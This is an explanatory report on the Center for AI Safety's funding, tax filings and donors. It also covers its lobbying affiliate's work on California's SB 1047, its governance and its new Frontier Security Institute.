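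Dickens thinks Open Philanthropy prefers groups that behave "respectably" and play down the risk of extinction, and that it avoids groups that work against AI companies. This theory is about the funder in general, but it could apply to CAIS. Other critics in the AI safety community have made similar complaints, and some doubt that CAIS would have produced its extinction statement if Hendrycks had been closer to Open Philanthropy.

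The timing fits this theory fairly well. CAIS published the statement in May 2023, its Action Fund's federal lobbying registration took effect in September, and the exit grant came in October. A cautious funder might have disliked the statement's bluntness about extinction, but the heads of three leading AI companies signed it, so it was hardly an attack on them. CAIS's best-known conflict with the industry came later, over SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Dickens credits CAIS with drafting the bill's original version. Legislators introduced it in February 2024, four months after the exit grant, although Open Philanthropy could have known about the plans beforehand.

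Dickens's own review also makes the theory harder to test, because Dickens praised CAIS for bringing extinction risk into mainstream debate while counting Open Philanthropy among its major funders. The theory is about Open Philanthropy's general preferences, and Dickens did not present it as an explanation for an exit.

The penalty tax on private foundations' lobbying could also have made CAIS less attractive to Good Ventures by adding work, but the legal rules did not require an exit. A private foundation may give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. CAIS had also moved much of its lobbying into the Action Fund. Open Philanthropy's advice to applicants allows grants that involve lobbying but treats them as a special case in the approval process.

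Another theory is that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, wanted to stop funding CAIS. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave several areas that together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving, and critics have accused it of avoiding controversial or right-leaning policy work. But CAIS received its exit grant in 2023, before that decision, and AI safety remained one of the foundation's main areas. Open Philanthropy also reports that its partners funded over 99.5 percent of the more than 3,500 grants it had formally recommended. The partners therefore rarely turned down a recommendation, but their preferences could still have had an effect, because staff who expected a refusal could decide not to recommend the grant.

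The dispute with FTX's estate is a weaker explanation for the exit, although the estate asked for its subpoena in the same month as the exit grant. A funder might hesitate to support a charity that could soon owe millions to FTX's creditors. But Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more general support that month, and a charity can use such money to pay a settlement. Open Philanthropy was also one of the main funders of Effective Ventures, which repaid the estate about four times what CAIS had received from FTX.

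An ordinary decision about priorities seems more likely than any of these. Open Philanthropy says it has informal calls with grantees about every six months, and what it learns from them is central to its renewal decisions. The exit grant came six months after the April grant, so it may have followed one of these calls. The staff could have thought well of CAIS and still judged that the next few million dollars would do more good elsewhere. They could also have expected CAIS, which had just become famous, to find other donors.

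As a donor, Dickens reached a similar decision about CAIS. Dickens had a good impression of the organization and was very optimistic about some of its work, especially the extinction statement, but thought it already had plenty of money and valued most of its other activities only moderately. A large foundation could have reasoned the same way without any disagreement over advocacy. If it did, it may have left out an explanation as a courtesy, because saying publicly that CAIS's work was good but not good enough would have made it harder for CAIS to find new donors.

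## Donors since 2023 and what the tax filings show

In 2024, the first full year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant, CAIS took in $10.2 million and spent $7.2 million. Jaan Tallinn, who gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), became its largest known donor, but public records do not identify the sources of most of its 2024 income.

### Income, spending and reserves

CAIS reported these figures on its Form 990s. The 2022 return covers only about nine months, because CAIS formed in April of that year.

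| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,660,060 | $816,760 | $5,843,300 |
| 2023 | $16,089,191 | $8,134,449 | $7,954,742 |
| 2024 | $10,235,085 | $7,163,607 | $3,071,478 |
| **Total** | **$32,984,336** | **$16,114,816** | **$16,869,520** |

CAIS's spending grew tenfold in 2023 and then fell by 12 percent in 2024. Its income fell by 36 percent in 2024, but 2023 is a poor baseline because Open Philanthropy recommended three of its four grants to CAIS that year. The last was the exit grant, which it meant to cover about a year of operations. Under accrual accounting, CAIS probably counted the whole exit grant as 2023 income, although much of the spending it supported came in 2024.

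At the end of 2024, CAIS had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $11,609,718. It spent about $597,000 a month that year, so its net assets would have covered a little over 19 months at the same rate. Charities often aim for a reserve of three to six months. The donor Michael Dickens decided in November 2024 that CAIS already had plenty of money, and he seems to have been right.

However, net assets can include computers, grants that donors have promised but not yet paid, and money that CAIS may spend only on a particular project. Without new donations, CAIS might therefore have run out of money for salaries in well under 19 months.

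The latest year in Impala's profile of CAIS is still 2024, and the charity's 2025 return may not have been due until mid-November 2026. Without new income or spending cuts, the reserve would have run out in August 2026. CAIS was still publishing research in September, so it must have raised more money, cut its spending, or both.

### Two gaps in the accounts

The first gap is in the 2022 return, which is missing at least $5 million of two gifts. FTX gave CAIS at least $6.5 million and Open Philanthropy's first grant was $5.16 million, about $11.7 million in total, but Cause IQ lists CAIS's contributions for the year as $6,658,500.

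The second gap is between the reported surpluses and the net assets. CAIS reported surpluses of $5.84 million for 2022 and $7.95 million for 2023, so if it started with nothing, it should have entered 2024 with about $13.8 million. But its net assets at the end of 2024 were $11.61 million, and subtracting that year's surplus of $3.07 million leaves only $8.54 million. The difference of about $5.26 million was not reported as an expense.

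The cause should appear in Part XI of Form 990, which starts with the year's opening net assets, adds the surplus, and then lists changes that bypass ordinary income and expenses. These include unrealized gains and losses on investments, corrections to earlier years, and "other changes", which the charity must explain in Schedule O. Refunds of donations from earlier years normally go under "other changes". The entry could be in either the 2023 or the 2024 return, because the $8.54 million was calculated by subtraction and is not a balance that CAIS reported.

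The cause of the gap is unknown, because the summaries by Cause IQ and Impala omit Part XI and no audit that explains the gap has come to light. Investment losses are unlikely to be the cause, since CAIS would have had to lose more than a third of its assets. Two other explanations are more plausible, and either would account for both gaps.

One possibility is that CAIS changed the year in which it recorded Open Philanthropy's first grant. It may have counted the $5.16 million as 2022 income, and its accountants may later have decided that it belonged in 2023, when Good Ventures firmly committed the money. To correct this, they would have added the grant to 2023 income and subtracted it from the opening balance. Adding up the income on the two returns would then count the grant twice.

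This would produce a gap of $5.16 million, within 2 percent of the actual gap. But it would mean that most of the FTX money bypassed CAIS's accounts, although FTX's lawyers described the payments as going to CAIS.

The other explanation is a refund to FTX's estate. CAIS would have counted the FTX money as income for 2022 and Open Philanthropy's grant as income for 2023, and later repaid about $5.26 million. That would be 81 percent of $6.5 million, more than the half that the estate asked GiveWell for and less than the full amount that Effective Ventures repaid. This explanation fits the lawyers' account, but the size of the gap is only weak evidence for it because the estate could have settled for almost any sum up to the full amount.

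CAIS's investment income in 2022, which Cause IQ lists as $47, is weak evidence for the first explanation. Under that explanation, most of CAIS's year-end assets were a pledge from Good Ventures, and pledges earn no interest. Under the second, CAIS would have held more than $5 million in cash for the last few months of the year, because FTX made its payments between May and September. Even at an interest rate of 0.01 percent, $5 million earns about $167 in four months. But many business bank accounts pay no interest. The balance sheet in the 2022 return lists cash and pledges separately, so it could settle this point.

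The $11.6 million reserve was free of the FTX claim if CAIS had already repaid the estate. If it had not, and the claim was still open, repaying the full $6.5 million would have left about $5.1 million, or less than nine months of spending.

### How the S-Process works

Tallinn became CAIS's main known backer while serving on its board. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as a board member. Most of his grants to CAIS came through the S-Process (the "S" stands for "simulation"), a method he developed with the mathematician Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others.

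According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, a charity can apply at any time, and SFF reviews the application in its next funding round. To be sure of a place in the round, the charity must win a speculation grant, which can also provide money before the round ends. The round's funders then agree on four to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, who read the applications.

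Each Recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, how quickly the value of further dollars falls, and at what point more money would be useless. These estimates form a curve, which SFF calls a marginal value function. Software then cycles through the Recommenders, each time assigning some money to the applicant where it would do the most good according to that Recommender's curves.

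Suppose a Recommender with $600,000 to allocate rates the first dollar to CAIS at 10 and the first dollar to a university laboratory at 6. Each rating falls by one point for every $100,000 that recipient gets. The first $400,000 goes to CAIS, because its rating stays above 6 until then. The ratings are then equal, so the two split the remaining $200,000 evenly. CAIS gets $500,000 in total and the laboratory gets $100,000. A second Recommender who rates CAIS at zero would give it nothing, but could not reduce the first Recommender's allocation.

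The Recommenders meet several times to discuss their estimates. They choose which applicants to discuss first by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many applicants as they like. They then revise their curves and rerun the simulation until their numbers become final at the last meeting. The funder draws a similar set of curves for the Recommenders to determine how much money to entrust to each one's judgment.

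The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained after its second round of that year that its process generally favors applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about. An applicant with a single strong supporter can receive more money than an applicant everyone likes mildly, so a large recommendation for CAIS does not mean that the whole group admired it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divided its 2024 round into a Main Track with six Recommenders and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. It also added an artificial Recommender that averaged everyone's curves. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,146,000 in recommendations for CAIS, with $1,050,000 from the Main Track, $77,000 from the artificial Recommender, $19,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. The recommendations for the Action Fund,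 CAIS's lobbying arm, followed almost the same pattern.

More than 90 percent of that recommendation for CAIS thus came from some or all of six people. Three of them agreed to be named: the blogger Scott Alexander, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, and Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting site Metaculus. SFF did not publish how much each person recommended.

The process puts independent judges between Tallinn and the charities, but he keeps a good deal of control. He helps choose the Recommenders and decides how much to trust each one. He can also adjust the final amounts, decline to pay, or make grants the process did not endorse. In 2023, for example, Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at MIT before the round had finished. The round's recommendation for the group was only $223,000.

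### What Tallinn gave

The amounts in the table below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) published list of recommendations, except in two cases where a speculation grant was larger than the final recommendation. Under SFF's rules, the charity then gets the larger sum, so the table lists $600,000 instead of $420,000 for the Action Fund in 2023, and $433,911 instead of $289,000 for CAIS in 2025.

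| Round | CAIS | Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $22,000 | None listed |
| 2023, second half | $909,000 | $600,000 |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $1,300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2024, S-Process | $1,146,000 | $1,621,000 |
| 2025 | $433,911 | $772,000 |
| 2026 | $135,000 | None listed |
| **Total** | **$3,945,911** | **$3,993,000** |

The Initiative Committee, an SFF channel outside the S-Process, supplied $2.3 million of the $7.9 million in the table. One of its grants to CAIS was $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal agency that administers export controls on goods such as advanced chips. Tallinn's other grants to CAIS were all for general support.

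Tallinn gave the two corporations almost equal amounts, but the Action Fund depended on his money much more. Cause IQ lists the Action Fund's 2023 revenue as $718,870, and Siviq, another database of nonprofit filings, lists its 2024 revenue as $3,577,153. If both corporations recorded Tallinn's grants in the years of the rounds, he supplied about 75 percent of the Action Fund's income over those two years and about 13 percent of CAIS's.

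Tallinn's support peaked in 2024, when the Action Fund received the largest recommendation in the S-Process round and CAIS the second largest, together about 15 percent of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommendations, a much larger total, but only about 3 percent was for the two corporations. In 2026 the main round grew to $63.6 million, and CAIS's share fell below 1 percent, even counting a matching pledge of $357,000.

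In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, in which the funder promises to match outside donations up to a limit, at a rate the charity chooses. In that year's round, the rate could range from 25 cents to four dollars for each outside dollar. A charity that accepted a pledge in place of some or all of an ordinary grant got a boost in the S-Process, because the software counted the outside money the pledge would attract. Almost three-quarters of what SFF recommended for CAIS in 2026 depended on CAIS raising money elsewhere.

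SFF does not explain the decline. The Recommenders change from round to round, and a new group may have preferred other applicants. CAIS's large reserve would also have made an extra dollar less valuable to it, and the curves measure that value. SFF lists only successful applicants, so the Action Fund may not have applied in 2026.

After its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also told other donors where it thought more money would be useful. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* suggested giving $320,000 of the next $5 million to CAIS and $140,000 to the Action Fund. For the next $10 million, it suggested $640,000 and $290,000. The Action Fund had received the larger recommendation in the round, but by this measure CAIS had more unmet need afterward.

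Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS, joined Tallinn as a funder in the 2026 round and gave to most of the organizations on the list, but not to CAIS. This is consistent with the 2023 exit but is weak evidence of a continuing objection, because Moskovitz also gave nothing in that round to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or to the Centre for the Governance of AI, both of which Tallinn funded.

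### Donors behind intermediaries

Some of CAIS's apparent donors only passed on other people's money. Cause IQ lists a $909,000 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give. In the second half of 2023, SFF recorded $893,000 for CAIS from its own process and $16,154 from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel process for which Tallinn was also the largest funder. The total is $909,154, which SFF's list rounds to $909,000. SFF sometimes sends grants through other organizations' donor-advised funds, so the Founders Pledge grant is almost certainly Tallinn's money, and adding it to SFF's figures would count it twice.

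In 2023, Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave CAIS $22,200 more than Open Philanthropy's February grant. SFF keeps its own donor-advised fund at the foundation, and Tallinn's first grant to CAIS, of $22,000, explains all but $200 of the difference.

The same foundation gave CAIS $1,050,540 in 2024, according to Grantable. This too could be Tallinn's money, since it is close to the $1,050,000 total of his $1 million Initiative Committee grant for general support and the $50,000 speculation grant from that year's round. But SFF says it processes Initiative Committee grants through a separate company. The Main Track's recommendation for CAIS was also $1,050,000, so the match may be a coincidence.

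The largest gift of 2024 is harder to trace. Impala puts it at more than $1.9 million and lists National Philanthropic Trust, another large sponsor of donor-advised funds, among CAIS's major funders. Grantable lists neither the trust nor any 2024 grant of that size. The gift may have come through the trust, in which case the donor would not appear in public records. It could also be Open Philanthropy's exit grant of $1.87 million, if Impala rounded that figure up.

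Grantable lists several smaller grants for 2024:

- Georgetown University gave $360,869 as a subaward, meaning that it passed on part of a grant from another funder.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, gave $333,333 for "Research to ensure AI Safety".
- Vanguard Charitable, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, gave $216,000.
- Manifold for Charity, which runs the funding site Manifund, gave $190,000 for a project on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models.
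- The Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation gave $100,000.
- Daffy's charitable fund gave $50,000, as it had in 2023.
- The Good Forever Foundation gave $1,000.

The OpenAI grant is notable because CAIS argues for rules that would bind OpenAI, but it made up only about 3 percent of CAIS's income that year. The grant was exactly a third of a million dollars, so it may have been one installment of a $1 million award.

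CAIS also received $22,000 from a special SFF round on hardware for governing the use of AI chips. That money came from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. For 2025, Impala lists the DW Gore Family Foundation, Good Ventures and Founders Pledge as funders but gives no amounts.

### How much has no named donor

The table below compares CAIS's income with the money that funders' pages and tax filings trace to a named donor. It counts Tallinn's grants as traced even if they passed through an intermediary. It leaves out money from Georgetown, Manifold for Charity, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy because that money originally came from other donors.

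| | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $12,485,288 | $0 | $12,485,288 |
| Tallinn | $931,000 | $2,446,000 | $3,377,000 |
| Other named donors | $0 | $456,333 | $456,333 |
| **Traced** | **$13,416,288** | **$2,902,333** | **$16,318,621** |
| Total revenue | $16,089,191 | $10,235,085 | $26,324,276 |
| **Not traced** | **$2,672,903 (17%)** | **$7,332,752 (72%)** | **$10,005,655 (38%)** |

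About 38 percent of CAIS's income for the two years therefore has no named donor. This figure assumes that CAIS counted Open Philanthropy's first grant as income in 2023, as it would have under either explanation for the gaps in the accounts. If CAIS counted the grant only in 2022, the share rises to 58 percent.

The split of untraced money between the years is less certain than the total. If CAIS recorded the exit grant in 2024, the untraced share for that year falls to 53 percent and the share for 2023 rises to 28 percent. CAIS may also have recorded some of Tallinn's 2024 grants as income in 2025, which would make the untraced share for 2024 larger. The untraced money also includes revenue other than donations, such as interest, which could have been substantial on a reserve of this size.

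Even so, the untraced $7.3 million for 2024 is slightly more than CAIS spent that year. If Impala is right that no single funder provided half of CAIS's revenue, the untraced money must have come from at least two sources. The return's Schedule B could show whether a few large donors gave most of that money.

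## The charity, the lobbying arm and the Washington institute

CAIS is a charity, so it may lobby only within limits. A second corporation, the Action Fund, has no fixed limit on lobbying and has lobbied since 2023. In June 2026 CAIS announced a third body, the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, which it called both a new organization and part of CAIS.

### How much a charity may lobby

By default, a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Congress did not define "substantial", and the IRS weighs all the circumstances, including the time of unpaid volunteers. Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by filing a short form, Form 5768, to choose the expenditure test instead. This test limits a charity's lobbying spending to a dollar amount based on what it spends on its charitable purposes that year, and unpaid work does not count toward the limit.

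The limit is a falling percentage of the charity's spending. For CAIS in 2024, it works out as follows.

| Part of CAIS's 2024 spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5,663,607 | 5% | $283,180 |
| **Total: $7,163,607** | | **$508,180** |

Under this test, CAIS could therefore have spent about $508,000 on lobbying that year. No more than a quarter of that, about $127,000, could have gone to grassroots lobbying, or urging the public to contact legislators. The true limits may be slightly lower, because the test leaves out some fundraising costs. The overall limit is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

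A charity that exceeds either limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. It loses its tax exemption if it regularly exceeds either limit by more than 50 percent, usually measured over four years.

The test defines lobbying narrowly. Direct lobbying means giving legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation. A message to the public generally counts only if it also encourages people to act, for example by calling their senator. CAIS's statement on extinction risk did not count because it took no position on any bill. Comments on an agency's regulations, such as export controls on chips, do not count, nor does advice that a legislative committee requests in writing. CAIS could do a great deal of policy work without using up its limit.

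The IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024), which covers lobbying, includes a table where charities that elected the expenditure test report four years of spending. If CAIS chose this test, its 2024 schedule could show its lobbying spending for every year since its founding. Cause IQ's summary of CAIS's return omits the schedule, so it doesn't show whether CAIS chose the test or how much it spent on lobbying.

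### The Action Fund's money and lobbying

The Action Fund formed in July 2023, two months after CAIS published the extinction statement. In September it hired Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, as its director. Its federal lobbying registration, which covered lobbying by its own employees, took effect on 11 September.

The table below combines 2023 figures from Intellispect, a database of nonprofit filings, with 2024 figures from Siviq.

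| | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Staff costs | $106,636 | $570,202 |
| Outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Outside lawyers | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $0 | $765,098 |
| Net assets at year-end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

About 73 percent of the Action Fund's 2024 spending went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, but it is unclear who they were. On its Form 990, the Action Fund had to name the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, and it reported that it had none. That would mean it spread $1.74 million over at least 18 contractors, so it seems more likely that the form is incomplete.

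Federal lobbying reports provide a second measure. Borderlon reports in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Safety and the similarly named Center for AI Policy each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. The article names the charity, but the lobbying registration belongs to the Action Fund. The amount is about 70 percent of the Action Fund's spending that year, which is plausible because its largest expense was Krovi's pay.

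The lobbying figure on the Action Fund's 2024 tax return includes state lobbying, in a year when the fund was promoting a major bill in California, but leaves out lobbying by the fund's own employees. The public quarterly reports cover only federal lobbying and are less precise, because the law requires lobbyists to report each quarter's amount only to the nearest $10,000, according to ProPublica.

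CAIS could legally have done the Action Fund's 2023 lobbying itself. Under the expenditure test, its lobbying limit that year would have been about $557,000, four times the Action Fund's entire budget. The Action Fund's founders probably expected to lobby much more later, and they did so in 2024.

If CAIS had done all of the Action Fund's work itself in 2024, the extra spending would have raised its lobbying limit to about $628,000. Outside lobbyists would have cost $501,237 of that, leaving less than $127,000 for lobbying by employees who cost $570,202. CAIS would have exceeded the limit if those employees had spent more than about 22 percent of their time on lobbying. Any legal work on bills would also have counted toward the limit. CAIS therefore probably needed the second corporation by 2024 to lobby on that scale.

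A 501(c)(4) may also support candidates for office, as long as this is not its primary activity. The Action Fund reported no campaign activity in 2024.

The Action Fund seems to have shrunk since then. It ended 2024 with enough money for about nine months at that year's rate of spending, and Tallinn, its main known donor, has given it less since. The fund's *Action Fund Team* page lists only Krovi, though it may leave out junior staff and consultants.

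The Action Fund has also changed how it describes its purpose. In its returns for 2023 and 2024, it said it promoted federal and state policies to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, which is also how CAIS describes its own mission. By July 2026, the Action Fund's website described its purpose as maintaining "U.S. leadership in AI" and protecting against national security threats. The priorities listed were chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, malicious uses of AI, and American leadership in global cooperation on safety. The website still asked donors to help reduce "global-scale risk", so the new wording may be aimed at lawmakers and may not reflect a complete change of purpose.

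### Sponsoring SB 1047

The Action Fund's best-known project was SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, which it co-sponsored with Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security Action California, an economic policy group. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that backs the bill and often helps to write it, find witnesses and lobby.

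State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a critical profile from a conservative research group, the bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators later removed the agency. The final version mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm. Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

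Sponsoring a bill is direct lobbying because it means asking legislators to pass specific legislation, so SB 1047 was an obvious project for the Action Fund. Most of the fund's 2024 spending on outside lawyers may also have gone to the bill. The fund classified 95 percent of those fees as program spending, which suggests that the lawyers worked mainly on policy rather than the fund's corporate affairs.

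Who paid for the earliest work is less clear. The donor Michael Dickens credits CAIS with drafting the original version of the bill, but people often use "CAIS" for both corporations. The Action Fund had two employees in 2023 and spent only $16,415 on lawyers that year, so CAIS's own staff may have done some of the drafting. If they did, CAIS had to count the cost of their time as its own lobbying, because the expenditure test treats drafting a bill for a legislator as lobbying. CAIS was well below its limit for 2023.

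The bill also drew attention to Hendrycks's interest in an AI safety company. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored that bill too, but the Action Fund did not.

### What the two corporations may share

The Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The justices pointed out that a charity could still lobby through an affiliated 501(c)(4), as long as it did not subsidize the affiliate.

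Most of the rules follow from that condition. The charity and its lobbying arm must be separate corporations with their own bank accounts and books, and their records must show that deductible gifts do not pay for the affiliate's lobbying. The same people may sit on both boards, but each board should meet and make decisions for its own corporation. If the people in charge ignore these boundaries, the IRS could treat the two as one organization and attribute all the lobbying to the charity.

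CAIS and its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, may share employees, offices, equipment and a name, but the Action Fund must pay its share of the costs. For example, if a CAIS lawyer who earns $150,000 spends 30 percent of her time on legislation for the Action Fund, the Action Fund should pay $45,000 of her salary and a similar share of her benefits and office costs. Both need timesheets to justify the split.

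The Action Fund may give money to CAIS freely, and CAIS may give the Action Fund a grant restricted to charitable work, such as research or education. If CAIS gives money without that restriction, the expenditure test counts the grant as CAIS's own lobbying, up to the amount the Action Fund spends on lobbying.

### Who controls the Action Fund

CAIS's executives helped run the Action Fund from the start. In 2023 Hendrycks was its president and Bri Treece, CAIS's chief operating officer, was its secretary, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. Krovi and a treasurer held the other two board seats. Intellispect lists Hendrycks as working five hours a week and Treece fifteen, both unpaid by the Action Fund.

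By the time of its 2024 return, the Action Fund had only two voting board members and counted one of them as independent. That member must have been Hendrycks, the head of CAIS. The return lists only two other people among the Action Fund's leaders and highest-paid staff, Krovi and Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer. Both received salaries from the Action Fund, so neither could count as independent under IRS rules.

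This was possible because the Action Fund reported that it was not related to any other organization. If it had treated CAIS as related, a salary from CAIS would have disqualified Hendrycks as well.

Its answer is defensible. The IRS generally considers one nonprofit to control another if it can appoint or remove most of the other's directors, or if its own directors, officers and employees hold most of the other's board seats. Hendrycks and Treece held exactly half of the seats in 2023 (two of four), and Hendrycks held exactly half in 2024 (one of two). The Action Fund also reported that nobody outside its board could appoint directors or veto the board's decisions.

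On the same return, the Action Fund reported that its accounts were part of a consolidated audit, which presents several organizations' finances as if they were one. Accountants usually consolidate nonprofits when one controls the other, and CAIS is the only obvious candidate for the other organization. But the return lists $2.49 million in audited expenses, far too little to include CAIS's spending. The preparer may have ticked the wrong box, or copied only the Action Fund's figures from a larger set of accounts.

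In practice, the Action Fund is hard to regard as independent of CAIS, because Hendrycks was president of one while running the other. Intellispect and Cause IQ both label the Action Fund "independent", but that label usually means only that an organization has its own tax exemption, unlike a local chapter covered by a national group's exemption.

The Action Fund's returns show no payments between it and CAIS. For both years, it reported zero contributions from related organizations, grants to other organizations and payments to affiliates. The first zero does not rule out a grant from CAIS, because the Action Fund did not treat CAIS as related and would have reported such a grant under other contributions. If the Action Fund recorded Tallinn's gifts in the years of SFF's rounds, about $1.03 million in contributions over the two years came from other donors, which is the most CAIS could have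 given. Schedule I of CAIS's return, which lists grants to other organizations, would show whether it gave anything.

CAIS may also have helped the Action Fund by sharing its office or staff. The Action Fund received $98,798 in donated services or facilities in 2024, which appear in its audited accounts but not in the income and expenses on its Form 990. It did not name the donor, but it paid no rent in 2023 and only $17,540 in 2024, and Cause IQ lists it and CAIS at the same address on Montgomery Street in San Francisco. The donor could also have been a law firm working for free.

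If CAIS donated all of this for lobbying, the value would have been less than a fifth of CAIS's own limit for 2024. The donation probably did not include Hendrycks's time. He again worked five hours a week for the Action Fund, which did not pay him and reported that no outside organization paid any of its leaders for their work there.

### The Frontier Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) introduced the Frontier Security Institute on 2 June 2026 and named a new president for the charity. CAIS calls the institute a "translation layer" between the developers of the most advanced AI and the people responsible for national security in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. The institute's first topics are how to secure advanced models, how military and intelligence users should test and operate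 them, and how AI affects stability between countries.

Most of its leaders come from government. Isaac "Ike" Harris, the executive director, served in the Navy for 23 years and commanded a destroyer. He later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, is a former acting Secretary of Commerce. Aaron Frank, a social scientist who used to work at the RAND Corporation, directs research.

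The *Frequently asked* page on a preview version of the Frontier Security Institute's website, from shortly before the launch, calls the institute a clearinghouse that would combine findings from AI companies that "cannot legally share with one another". This is probably a reference to competition law. The institute would also test claims about what the most advanced models can do, and summarize the results for officials who have to buy or regulate the models.

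The Frontier Security Institute planned a program with Scale AI on how the Pentagon buys and tests AI. Another program would study how AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers. A third, with George Mason University, would offer federal policymakers a one-week certificate course on AI policy.

By July the institute had appointed 14 advisory fellows from defense, intelligence and technology. They support the assessments, war games and briefings it produces for government offices, congressional staff and the intelligence community, according to *Frontier Security Institute Names Its First Class of Fellows*, a press release reposted by 01net.

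The Frontier Security Institute describes its work on its *For AI Researchers* page as "Translation, not lobbying." This is plausible under tax law, which counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying. The institute could advise the Pentagon on how to test a model, or teach congressional staff how models work, without lobbying in that sense. If it urged the same staff to add a testing requirement to the annual defense bill, that would normally be lobbying. The separate law on lobbying disclosure also covers contacts with senior executive officials about federal programs and contracts, so the institute's staff might have to register as lobbyists for some work that does not count against a charity's lobbying limit.

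It is unclear whether the institute is a separate legal body. In the June announcement, CAIS calls it "a new Washington, D.C.-based organization" but also "Frontier Security Institute at CAIS", and Hendrycks says it extends CAIS's mission. The preview website calls it "an independently governed affiliate" and CAIS its parent. "Affiliate" has no single legal meaning, but "independently governed" implies that the institute has its own board, which an ordinary department of CAIS would not have.

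All of these descriptions could be accurate if the institute began inside CAIS and was to become a separate charity later. New nonprofits often start inside an existing one while they wait for their own tax exemption. The institute could also be a company wholly owned by CAIS, which would be legally separate but normally count as part of CAIS for tax purposes. The tax returns for 2026, due in 2027, should help settle the question, because CAIS would have to list a related organization or wholly owned company on Schedule R, and a separate charity would normally file its own return.

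The institute's legal form matters to donors because a gift to a department of CAIS is legally a gift to CAIS, and the department's spending appears in CAIS's accounts. A separate charity would have its own donors and publish its own finances. CAIS did not name a funder or give a budget when it announced the institute, so the institute's legal form will largely determine how much the public can learn about its money.

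However, a separate charity would not necessarily allow more lobbying. Under the expenditure test, charities form an affiliated group if one has enough votes on another's board to control its decisions, or if one's governing documents bind it to the other's positions on legislation. If at least one of them has chosen to use the test, the group shares a single limit based on its combined spending. CAIS and the institute could each have their own limit only if the institute's board were independent in practice. The rule does not apply to the Action Fund because it is not a charity.

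## Staff, leaders and board

CAIS reported five employees for 2022. It has grown since, but no reliable later headcount has been found. Hendrycks has led it from the start, but since 2025 he has brought in a chief operating officer to raise money and a president to lead research and strategy. Critics have paid more attention to his ties to AI companies, especially the stake he held in the startup Gray Swan while the Action Fund was promoting SB 1047.

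### Headcount and spending

The employee count on a Form 990 includes everyone who received a wage statement from the organization for the calendar year, even if they left partway through. It excludes contractors, and usually also fellows on stipends and academics who write papers with CAIS or run experiments on its compute cluster. A paper like *A Definition of AGI*, with more than thirty authors, can therefore make CAIS's staff look much larger than it is.

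In 2022 CAIS spent $391,675 on pay, benefits and payroll taxes, according to Intellispect. That was 48 percent of its spending, and rent was another 11 percent. Total spending was about $163,000 per employee. CAIS existed for only about nine months of that year, so the full-year rate was roughly $218,000 per employee.

The evidence for later years is thin. Built In LA's *Center for AI Safety*, an undated profile on a job site, lists 25 employees but cites no source. If CAIS had 25 employees in 2024, it spent about $287,000 per employee that year.

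Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of the charity's reported pay, lists seven paid people for 2024, who earned about $1.36 million in total. A charity must list its officers and directors on the form, along with the five highest-paid other employees who earned more than $100,000. The lowest-paid of the seven earned $144,000, so the rest of the staff probably earned less. Even if 18 more people had each earned $144,000, total pay would have been about $3.9 million, leaving roughly $3 million for payroll taxes, computing, rent, prizes and other expenses.

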